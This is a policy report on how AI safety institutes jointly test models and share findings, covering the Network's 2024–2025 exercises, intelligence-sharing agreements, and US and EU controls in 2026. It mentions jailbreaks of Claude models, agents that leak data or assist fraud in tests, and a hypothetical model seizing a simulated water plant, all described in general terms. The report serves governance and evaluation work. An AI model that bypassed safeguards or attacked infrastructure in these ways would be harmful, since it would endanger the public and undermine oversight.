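| July 2025 | Models under code letters, A to F | Data leaks and fraud by agents, in nine languages; cyber tasks | Not among the listed participants |

For the first exercise, staff from the three leading institutes met weekly and ran the same tests on the same model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason in writing. The US team got 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found that the scores differed because their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text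 in different ways and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%, which lowered its error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%.

The gap was wider on SQuAD2.0, a reading test, although no team had made a mistake. Some of the test's questions can't be answered from the text, to check whether a model will make something up. On a score that combines precision and completeness, the US team got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The Americans had asked the model to reason in writing and had spent longer improving the instructions they gave it, and debugging can't settle how much effort testers should put in.

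In the second exercise, members translated questions on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, producing 6,000 new prompts in languages including Cantonese and Telugu. A second AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades. According to the Network's report, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers found errors in several, especially Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers also disagreed among themselves, despite detailed guides.

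In the cyber part, Britain ran Mistral Large on 40 public tasks, ten times each in two languages, and on 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark, also ten times each. This time the members agreed on prompts in advance and all used Inspect. They found that they spent much less time than in November working out why their results differed.

By July 2025 the members had moved on to testing agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools for checking whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. Singapore led this part, and France and Kenya wrote new tasks. The agents behaved safely in about 40% of cases in English. The highest rate of safe behavior in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with roughly 99% in an earlier exercise where models only had to answer questions. The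 two models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages.

Britain led the cyber tests, working with the EU's AI Office and Australia. The testers ran two open models on public tasks and changed one setting at a time. One model did worse as they raised the "temperature", which controls how random its output is, while the other hardly changed. Faults in the virtual machines affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may have been too low. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt brought almost no extra successes. The members warned that this might not hold for stronger models, and AISI's 2026 work on larger budgets confirmed their warning. Shared settings therefore go out of date, and an institute that keeps using old ones will underestimate newer models.

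The American role shrank from one exercise to the next. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's industry department, doesn't list the United States among the participants in the February exercise, though the Network's report credits it with input and analysis. For July, neither AISI nor Australia's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists it at all. The United States remained in the Network, and CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. CAISI's stated aims there include practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The United States, which has most of the leading developers, has helped to write the Network's guidance while taking less part in its tests.

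### What the 2026 guidance fixes

The Network turned its attention to measurement when it dropped "safety" from its name. Britain became its coordinator for 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the points of agreement that members published in February. They agreed that testers should state their purpose before they start and report each evaluation separately, including the elicitation they used and the uncertainty of the result, in enough detail for others to repeat it.

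Five months later, at a meeting in Seoul, the Network completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Most of its advice addresses problems found in the exercises. Its most useful idea is to treat grading separately from prompting. Testers should always grade in the same way, or they end up comparing graders. Whether they should also prompt in the same way depends on the purpose. To measure a model's best performance, they should fit the prompts to the model, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about its ability. On this view, the three SQuAD2.0 scores could all be sound, provided that each team reported how much effort it had made.

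The Network also tells testers to tune their prompts on different tasks from those on which they report results. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, then 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Testers should keep complete logs and record the model version, the company hosting it and every setting, since the same model can perform worse on one host than on another. Where a model grades the results, people should check a sample of its grades. They should also read transcripts of failed attempts, which is how the members found the faulty virtual machines in 2025.

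The Network's guidance, however, leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, assessments that need specialist experts and studies of how much a model helps a human. These kinds of test produce the most worrying findings, such as those from AISI's simulated network attacks and its study of virus protocols. The guidance also leaves out how to build a new test and how to interpret a result. Much of the advice would apply to agents too, but for now it does not properly cover the Network's own latest exercise. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as the priority for the next round.

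AI companies also want common methods. The business magazine Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, while submitting models to AISI, have repeatedly objected that British and American tests are not standardised. A company can reasonably complain if one product gets two different scores. But it also benefits from a single, predictable test that it can prepare for, so governments should be careful about how much they concede. Agreeing on grading and record-keeping gives companies most of what they can fairly ask for, while leaving each institute free to prompt models as hard as it likes.

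In February, the Network's list of open questions included what testers should share and what they should withhold. In July, Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, while using "selective disclosure", which means withholding items such as biological or cyber datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. This is sensible advice on what to publish, but it doesn't include a way for one government to send the withheld material to another.

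### Shared methods without shared secrets

The three exercises therefore did little to pass on the findings that governments most want. Members practised on school mathematics, translated safety questions and public hacking puzzles, and most of the models were free to download. Officials who took part learned a good deal about how to test a model, but nothing about what an unreleased one could do. In a small exception, France gave a British team a cyber benchmark that it had built for its own use, and the team ran it and reported the results to the group. France thus shared unpublished material with another government, but the material was a test and not a finding about a dangerous model.

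The Network's defenders can argue that common methods have to come first, and the first exercise supports them. Three capable institutes ran the same school mathematics problems on the same model and got scores more than six points apart, and they found out why only by reading each other's code. If one of them had sent the others a secret score on a virus-design test, the recipients could not have spotted a similar fault. Harmless tasks also let members without secure facilities take part, and staff who have debugged code together every week will find it easier to trust each other's results later.

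Britain and the United States, however, didn't wait for common methods. They ran the pilot exercise and the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same autumn and published the results a day apart. They dealt with differences in method as they went along, during the short time that Anthropic gave them. Unlike most members, they had access to the model and enough trust in each other to share it. Agreeing on methods such as token budgets will not give other members, such as Kenya, early access to American models.

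The methods-first approach is also slow. Twenty months passed between the first exercise and the first best-practice document. Over roughly that time, the best models went from solving about a third of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks to completing a 32-step attack on a simulated network.

The work on methods can still make secret findings more useful once a government decides to send them. The sender could attach its own score on a public test that every member has run on the same public model. If that score is well below everyone else's, the recipients know that the sender's team tends to get less out of a model, and they can treat the secret figure as a minimum. Members would need to replace the shared test regularly, since GSM8K was already too easy for Llama in 2024. The sender would also want assurance that the recipients will not pass the figure on. Intelligence services use a rule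 called originator control for this purpose, which requires the supplier's consent before information is shared further.

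## Intelligence-sharing rules applied to AI findings

Allied intelligence services have exchanged secrets under written rules since the 1940s. The rules cover who may read a report, whom those readers may tell about it, and how to write a version for wider release. A government that classified a finding about an AI model could send it to its allies in the same way.

### UKUSA and later agreements

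In March 1946 Britain and the United States agreed to keep sharing signals intelligence, which agencies gather by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The pact became known as the UKUSA agreement. Statewatch's *National Archive publishes details of the 1946 UKUSA agreement for first time* dates Canada's entry to 1948 and Australia's to 1956. These four countries and New Zealand form the Five Eyes. The partners kept the pact's existence secret, and according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*, the British agency GCHQ did not officially acknowledge it until 2006.

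*UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a declassified file from the US National Security Agency, includes a 1956 redraft that the US and British agencies had agreed informally. Under it, each side sends the other its intelligence "continuously, currently, and without request". Either side may hold back a finished product only if the other agrees. Each side has more freedom to withhold methods, but must notify the other and describe what is missing well enough to convey its significance.

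AI testers could adopt the rule about methods. An institute that won't reveal how it got a high score could still tell its partner that it gave the model extra training and that the score would have been much lower without it. The partner would then know what kind of attacker the score applies to.

However, the published text would not oblige anyone to share an AI finding, because it covers foreign communications, and a test of an American company's model on American computers doesn't involve any. The agreement's scope may have widened since it was written. Privacy International, a campaign group, sued the US government for documents on the alliance but had not obtained the current agreement when it wrote *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018).

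The same lawsuit brought out a 1961 agreement between Britain and the United States on classified information in general, which would suit an AI finding better. The receiving government undertakes to:

- keep the information from any third government unless the sender approves;
- protect it to substantially the same degree as the sender does;
- use it only for the purpose given;
- respect private rights, such as trade secrets.

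The promise about third governments is originator control, which means the receiving government can't pass on the findings without the consent of the government that supplied them. The promise about trade secrets would help a company whose unreleased model the report covers, though the company isn't a party to the agreement.

Governments outside the Five Eyes rely on similar agreements. The text of one between Washington and Brussels, the Council of the European Union's *Agreement between the European Union and the government of the United States* (2007), shows how a secret American document would reach EU officials:

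1. Before anything moves, security officials on both sides agree that the recipient can protect it. They may inspect each other's arrangements.
2. The sender marks the document with its own name and a level of secrecy. The agreement matches the two systems, so that the American "Secret" corresponds to the European "Secret UE".
3. The document goes to a registry at the Council in Brussels, which forwards it to the member states and the European Commission. In exceptional cases, the sender can limit it to particular officials.
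4. Only people whose duties require the information may read it, and from "Confidential" upwards they also need a security clearance. High rank is not enough.
5. The recipient needs the sender's written approval to use the information for another purpose, pass it on, give it to a contractor or lower its classification.
6. If the recipient loses the document or suspects a leak, it must tell the sender and investigate.

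The forwarding rule could deter an American official from sharing a sensitive finding. If each of the EU's 27 member states had an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 42%. The official would probably limit the finding to a few named recipients or not send it. If Washington sent a finding as a security warning to the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, the rule on purposes would bar the office from using it in a case against the developer without written approval.

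### Markings and sanitising

A document's level of secrecy reflects how much harm a leak would do. A release marking limits readers by nationality. "NOFORN" keeps an American document from all foreigners, and "REL TO USA, FVEY" opens it to the Five Eyes. Codewords limit it further, to people whom an agency has briefed on a particular source. Under NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), Britain and the United States used CREAM for intelligence from deciphered messages and IVORY for what analysts learned from the pattern of radio traffic. The codeword had to appear on every sheet, and each country kept a complete list of the people it had briefed.

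The regulations also contain an early rule for sanitising, which means rewriting a secret report to keep the warning but remove anything that would reveal its source or method. An officer who had to warn someone outside the list was to word the message so that nobody could trace it to an intercept, leaving out names, times, positions and other specific data from the original. American reports today may have a "tear line", with the secret version above it and a version for wider release below.

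The British and Americans also worried about what an enemy could learn from their actions. Before attacking a target they had found through intercepts, they were to send out reconnaissance or use some other deception so that the enemy would think they had found it another way.

### An invented finding and its readers

In a hypothetical case, American testers try an unreleased model on a simulated water company. The model takes control of the company's plant in 7 of 20 attempts, each time through a previously unknown flaw in a device that engineers use to log in from home. The testers designed the simulation partly from intercepted messages in which a foreign hacking group discussed its targets. Their report contains the attack code and quotes the intercepts, so they mark it Top Secret and NOFORN. They then write versions for other readers.

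| Reader | What the reader receives | What the reader does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared American officials who need it | The full report | Nothing is missing |
| GCHQ and cleared staff at AISI | Secret, for the Five Eyes: a model due out in two months took over a simulated water plant in 7 of 20 attempts, with nobody defending it | Attack code, intercepts, prompts, computing budget |
| Selected EU officials | Confidential: models close to release can attack industrial networks through remote-login devices | Score, developer's name, test design |
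| Water companies | Public advice to take remote-login devices off the internet | Any mention of a test |
| Japan's AI institute | The same public advice, unless Washington approves more | Everything else |

The writers have to consider what a reader could work out from each version. Advice that named the device's maker would show attackers where to look for the flaw. Advice sent only to water companies would still reveal the industry, so the agencies might address it to everyone who runs industrial equipment. The maker needs details of the flaw to fix it, but whether it gets them depends on an equities process, in which a government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use.

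Sanitising makes the finding harder to interpret. Without the prompts and the computing budget, AISI can't tell whether 7 in 20 is close to the model's limit or far below it. The EU officials don't know that the simulated plant had no defenders, because that caveat was removed along with the test design, so they may overestimate the risk to well-guarded sites.

If Britain then learns that Norwegian water companies use the same device, it can't pass the finding to Norway until Washington approves. Washington might agree, refuse or write a vaguer version, and the model could be on sale before the answer comes.

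AISI might also test the model itself and find the same ability. It would own that result, but it might struggle to show that the American report had not guided the test. An institute that accepts a secret report may therefore lose some of its freedom to publish its own findings.

### The Binyam Mohamed case

Originator control binds governments, but a court may still order a government to disclose what its partner sent, as an English case about torture shows.

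Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, was arrested in Pakistan in 2002 and later held by the United States at Guantanamo Bay. He said British authorities were involved in his ill-treatment while he was under American control. The High Court gave a judgment in his case on 21 August 2008 but left out seven short paragraphs summarising CIA documents about his treatment. David Miliband, the foreign secretary, wanted them kept secret. In a certificate quoted in a later judgment, published by the National Archives, he wrote that disclosure would "seriously harm the existing intelligence sharing arrangements" with the United States.

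In October 2009 the High Court decided to publish the paragraphs, and the government appealed. All three Court of Appeal judges upheld the decision on 10 February 2010, according to the court's official summary, *Mohamed, R (on the application)* (2010). The Foreign Office then published the paragraphs.

The British government failed to keep the disputed paragraphs in the Binyam Mohamed case secret, but maintained that the judgment upheld originator control. Its statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *Binyam Mohamed torture evidence must be revealed, judges rule* (2010), accepted publication "in the light of disclosures in the US court". The White House warned that the ruling would "complicate the confidentiality" of the intelligence relationship between the two countries, according to Newsday's *Intelligence ties between UK and US in jeopardy*. Michael Clarke argued in *Judgment undermines intelligence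 co-operation* that states share little information of any value without tight control over it.

The alliance survived the ruling. Four months later, GCHQ and the NSA jointly published the early UKUSA papers, and NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) called the agreement the continuing foundation for cooperation. Outsiders can't know whether American officials sent Britain less intelligence afterward. In 2013 Parliament passed the Justice and Security Act, which lets courts consider secret evidence in closed hearings in more civil cases.

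If Britain barred a foreign AI developer from public contracts because of a secret American test, the developer might sue and ask how the testers had reached their result. Britain could drop the ban, risk an order to disclose, or ask for a closed hearing, which would leave the developer unable to answer the evidence properly. The public interest in disclosure would be weak if the material contained attack code, but much stronger if a government had punished a company because of a faulty test.

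### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries issued a joint warning about frontier AI, the most capable models. All of the agencies except the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency belong to their country's signals intelligence service, and no AI institute signed the warning.

The *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026) predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and warns that "the timeline is not years, it is months." It asks company boards to treat cyber risk as their own responsibility and to use AI in defence. It also recommends connecting fewer systems to the internet, installing updates faster, dealing with unsupported equipment, tightening access controls and rehearsing for a breach. The agencies concede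 that these measures "are not new".

The statement gives no evidence for the prediction, such as a named model, test result, threshold or source. It also doesn't specify what will happen within months, and journalists interpreted it in ways that would lead a security manager to plan differently. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* presented the prediction as advanced hacking abilities becoming broadly available to the public within the year. CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* reported that the best models would soon surpass current security expertise. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) described the danger as someone using powerful models in attacks.

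Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) described the alliance's three-page statement as "light on details". New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre's notice, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), was slightly more specific, mentioning AI's ability to find and exploit flaws at "unprecedented speed and scale".

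The agencies could have cited better evidence without revealing anything, because AISI's April scores for Claude Mythos Preview were already public. Readers can't tell whether the agencies based the warning on a secret report or on published results.

The agencies were writing for company directors, who may well respond better to a short message from five governments than to a table of benchmark scores. The joint signature also showed that the five countries agreed. But a government would have learned almost nothing from the message about which models to worry about or how its own tests compared.

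### Who can read a secret finding

Security clearances are an obstacle for AI institutes because background checks slow recruitment. Under the US–EU agreement, each person's home government does the checks, so the AI Office depends on the security authorities of many countries. Outside contractors need both a clearance and the sender's consent. Under an annex to the 1961 agreement between Britain and the United States, firms owned or controlled by a third country are normally ineligible for classified contracts. This could affect the security companies that help AISI build its tests.

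Sharing a secret report only with cleared intelligence officers makes mistakes harder to find. The officers may not notice faults in the tests, and the scientists who would notice them can't read the report. The Network's members found faults in their tests by reading one another's code and transcripts.

The 1946 regulations also barred agencies from sending intelligence to any ministry through which it might reach a commercial competitor. AISI is part of a ministry that also promotes British technology companies, so an American official might hesitate to send AISI secrets about an American product.

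Five Eyes membership reflects a wartime alliance rather than skill in testing AI. New Zealand is a member but isn't in the Network. Japan, South Korea, France and Singapore are in the Network but not in the Five Eyes, even though Singapore led the Network's tests of agents.

These four countries are not completely cut off. Japan and South Korea have their own security agreements with Washington. Documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed that France exchanged signals intelligence with the Five Eyes under an arrangement codenamed Lustre. France can also receive American documents through the EU registry.

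Agreements on protecting shared classified information take time to set up. The EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *Agreements on the security of classified information*, lists agreements with 17 partners, none of them Japan, South Korea or Singapore. The EU and South Korea decided to start negotiating one at their summit on 10 June 2026, according to *EU and South Korea vow deeper cooperation on trade and defense* (2026). South Korea's president told reporters he hoped the talks would conclude quickly, Herald Business reported. An agreement does not guarantee that the parties will share information, since the 17 partners include Russia.

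### Errors and over-classification

Secrecy also makes errors more harmful, because fewer people can catch them. Privacy International cites the case of Maher Arar. The United States received inaccurate Canadian intelligence about him, detained him for 12 days, and then sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. Governments have also applied originator control to their own oversight bodies, so a committee that wants to examine a shared report may need a foreign agency's consent. Privacy International thinks the committee is unlikely to get it.

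An AI finding is easier to check than most intelligence. Nobody can repeat an intercepted phone call, but any competent institute that knows the test method can repeat the test once the model is on sale. If the method is kept secret, other institutes cannot check the finding this way.

Over-classification may be the hardest problem to fix. Officials get into trouble for leaks much more often than for excessive secrecy, so they have reason to choose the higher level. The US government also tests some models under a classified framework, so more findings will be secret from the start. Under the US–EU agreement, both sides accept that they should lower a classification once the danger passes, but only the sender may do it. The recipient has to wait for written consent even if the document appears to include declassification instructions.

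Under the 1946 regulations, the duty to protect intercepts never expired, and people who knew of them had to keep silent even after the information appeared in the press. Under a similar rule, an AISI scientist could not confirm a finding that the model's developer had already published. Such rules suit code-breaking, where a success stays valuable for as long as the enemy uses the code, but not cyber evaluations, whose scores may be out of date within a year.

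A sender could reduce the problem by setting a date or event that ends secrecy for each part of a report. For example, the evaluation score could become public when the developer releases the model, and details of a software flaw could become public once most users have installed the fix. A dangerous biological method could stay secret indefinitely.

### A record of eighty years

Intelligence officials can reply that states have shared secrets through intelligence agreements for longer than by any other route. UKUSA turned 80 in March 2026 and has remained in force after the Cold War, the Mohamed judgment and Snowden's leaks. The Network is two years old and has hardly handled secrets, so nobody knows how well its members would guard them.

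The argument for sharing AI findings under intelligence rules is strong when the findings will stay dangerous for years and only a few specialists need to see them, such as details of how a model helped design a pathogen. Intelligence agencies already have secure networks, cleared staff and long experience of working together. The argument is much less persuasive for a warning that thousands of hospitals need within weeks. A new group of institutes that copied the rules would not gain the trust that the Five Eyes built up over decades of daily work, though AISI can draw on that trust because its country is a member.

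This route also depends on the sender's willingness to share, so allied governments receive only what the United States chooses to send. The EU's agreements expressly leave each side free to send nothing, and neither the published UKUSA text nor the 1961 agreement requires the United States to tell Britain what it learns about an American company's model.

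## How the home state controls what other governments learn

The home state, the state under whose law a model's developer operates, can act before any finding exists, whereas intelligence rules apply to findings that a government already holds. It can keep foreign testers away from the model and keep its own tests and results secret. The United States did both in 2026, and because most leading developers are American, it largely determined what other governments could learn about the strongest models.

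| Date (2026) | US measure | What other governments lost | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Access to the strongest models during a US review of up to 30 days | Voluntary for developers |
| Reported 10 June | Instruction to CAISI to stop publishing capability reports | US results on leading models | Order to an agency |
| 12 June | Commerce Department directive to Anthropic | Any use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding |
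| Early August | Framework for cyber tests | Nothing they had before, but the framework is secret | Voluntary for developers |
| Reported 24 September | Request to OpenAI and Anthropic | AISI's tests of new models before release | Request |

### A secret threshold

Executive Order 14409 set up a government review of models with strong cyber abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how a model passes through it:

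1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Those that do become "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that has agreed to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer can then release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

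The order does not publicly define a covered frontier model, and the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners. If Washington told Tokyo that a new model was covered, Tokyo would learn that the NSA was worried, but not whether the model could break into a bank or only into a small office. Tokyo could conclude even less from a model's absence from the list. The tests measure only cyber abilities, so a model that greatly helped someone make a biological virus might never come near the threshold.

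The Federation of American Scientists objects that one official both writes the standard and judges models by it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. The Network's first joint exercise showed that mistakes are fairly likely. The federation suggests having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have secure buildings and defence department contracts, and they don't depend on developers for funding. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

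Few organisations know as much as the NSA about how skilled attackers work, and every extra assessor adds time and another place from which the tests could leak. The federation accepts that there would be a delay but thinks it manageable. A second assessor would help allies somewhat by making the American verdict, which they have to take on trust, more reliable, but they would not see any more of the evidence. They might gain more from the federation's other proposal, that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. A foreign power company or testing institute could then at least work out whether it had any chance of qualifying.

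The government finished the detailed framework for the tests in early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it met the deadline in the June order, that developers can decline to take part, and that talks on the next steps had begun. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to see the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

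Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since leaked tasks are of little further use as tests. But AISI also withholds its tasks and still publishes an outline of them. If the US government did the same, its allies could judge what its evaluation results meant.

### The order to CAISI

*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 10 June 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* story that the administration had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. CAISI's public reports had been available to any government, including those with no testers of their own.

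CAISI still published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI on 23 July, six weeks after the reported order. Kimi K3 is Chinese, so the order may have covered only American models, or officials may have made an exception. Either way, CAISI publicly reported a Chinese model's weaknesses while its results on American models became harder to find. A foreign government that relied only on American reports could get a skewed picture of which models are dangerous.

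Washington can reasonably withhold scores for unreleased models to keep Beijing from measuring the American lead. Once a model is released, secrecy mostly affects governments that can't run their own tests. Because AISI continued to publish on American models through the autumn, much of the Network came to use the British reports as a substitute. That made the later dispute over AISI's access more important to countries that had no part in it.

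### The directive of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with restrictions on sensitive topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It released Mythos 5, which has a similar technical foundation, only to trusted partners. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the company received a directive that Friday to block all foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export, which may explain why the ban applied to them.

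Anthropic serves its customers from shared cloud computers and could not easily sort them by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that several accounts call the directive the first export control on particular AI models, as opposed to chips. As Anthropic understood it, the government was worried about a way of jailbreaking Fable 5. Someone had published a jailbreak on X two days earlier. The company called the directive disproportionate.

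Anthropic had a point, since testers find jailbreaks in most models. AISI could routinely get round the safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and nobody withdrew it. The government could reply that Fable 5 was far more capable, and that Anthropic itself had warned that the model could cause serious damage without its safeguards. Other governments could not check either argument. A rule based on nationality applies to an ally's testers unless someone writes an exception, and once the models were off, nobody abroad could test whether the safeguards had failed.

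The shutdown was temporary. By 7 October the research group Epoch AI had published experiments on Fable 5 in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, and in November Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2. But the episode showed that a home state can cut off every foreign user from a product within hours, including those who had begun to rely on it for defence.

Until July, Anthropic and OpenAI each chose who got early access to their strongest cyber models, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story, cites two people who said the administration had begun to decide which companies and organisations could have the newest models. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private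 companies' releases.

Both accounts may be true, because choosing who gets a model early is different from approving its launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes a shift of power from the companies to the government. A foreign bank or ministry that wants a model early may now have to persuade the US government as well as the developer.

### The request to keep models from AISI

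In September Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 and said it was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI did not get access. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Stan. Kelly counted the request as AISI's second setback that month.

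A senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". It was not the practice in 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. The order of 2 June may have replaced that cooperation with a system in which American agencies go first.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the companies whose unreleased models AISI could test again. DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner, so a country can host a leading laboratory and still need another government's goodwill to test its models.

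Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days without access matches the time between the two press reports. The real gap was probably longer, at least for Anthropic's models, because the company had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when Politico's story appeared.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, describes developers as free to give Britain early access without running afoul of the administration. In the reversal, Washington withdrew an objection without promising Britain anything, and developers can still refuse to share. The arrangement seems to be working, since AISI has published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards disabled, which requires the developer's help.

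### Does waiting make American systems safer?

The White House says it wants to secure US systems before partners receive the models. That aim is reasonable, and thirty days is not long for an ally to wait.

The delay can be long enough to matter. Suppose a developer gives a covered model to American agencies on 1 March and they keep it for the full 30 days. If Britain's AISI receives it on 31 March, a light round of automated tests, which takes one to two weeks, would finish between 7 and 14 April. If the developer also launches the model on 31 March, the public, including criminals, will have had it for one to two weeks before Britain gets its first results.

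A rougher version of this happened in September, when the request to hold back Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna became public after the models were already on sale. Keeping a model from an ally protects American systems only until the public can get it. AISI could have tested the models as an ordinary customer, with the safeguards on, but it would have learned little about what a determined attacker could get out of them.

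Britain and the United States also run much of the same software. If a model can find a flaw in a product that both countries use, excluding British testers leaves the flaw open in Britain and shuts out people who might have helped find it sooner. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing. That work also benefits American companies and their customers.

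Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told the *Guardian* that the leading AI companies' security could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, a rival state might have a model while Britain is still waiting for access. The remedy is better security at the companies, which a rule about allies would not improve.

Allies have reason to worry about the delay. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. AISI's results are one of the centre's sources of advance warning. Earlier access would have given British defenders more time to prepare for what the newest models can do, though it might not have prevented any of these attacks.

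### What Britain can do without Washington

Only legislation could give AISI the power to demand a model. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Companies have cooperated with AISI partly because it is not a regulator, so a power to compel them could reduce the goodwill it now depends on. A British law would also have little effect against a conflicting American order. If the two governments gave a developer opposite instructions, it would probably obey the American government and, if necessary, delay its launch in Britain.

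Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access, help build a British industry of private testing firms, and research ways of verifying what AI systems and their developers do. They argue that AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. Their plan is sensible as insurance, but it would not replace early warnings, because a hospital cannot use a method for verifying claims to find out what next month's model can do.

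Britain's other option is to share what it does learn with governments in the same position. On 13 October, two days after the *Telegraph*'s report, Britain and Canada renewed an AI partnership that dates from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists three areas of work. The two governments will:

- cooperate on security standards that each can recognise;
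- share more information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting;
- hold regular exchanges on the abilities of frontier models, new risks and evaluation methods.

They will also "explore" exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations, which commits them to very little. The reference to the Five Eyes is the most useful part because it connects the two AI institutes to an existing channel for sharing secrets. If AISI found that an unreleased model could break into a type of hospital network, it could send a classified report to Canada's cyber agency. Scientists at the Canadian institute would need security clearances to read the report.

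Under the agreement, AISI can share its own results, subject to its promises to the developer. If part of the report came from an American agency, originator control requires Britain to ask Washington before passing it on. The two countries can therefore pool their methods and their own test results, but the agreement gives neither of them a new way to obtain an American model.

### The EU's power to demand information

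The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The company must keep technical documentation that includes its evaluation results, and must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which the leading models easily exceed. Developers of models with systemic risk must run evaluations, including adversarial tests in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and describe both their methods and their results.

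If the documents are not enough, the Commission can go further:

1. It can ask for any additional information it needs to judge whether the company is complying. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline.
2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, even to its source code.
3. It can order the company to restrict or withdraw the model.
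4. It can fine a company that refuses, or that gives false information, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these rules. None of the steps depends on American consent, and AISI has nothing comparable.

In return, officials must keep what they learn confidential. The Act protects trade secrets, source code, public and national security, and information a member state has classified. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, must guard it against hackers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can still warn other authorities of a danger.

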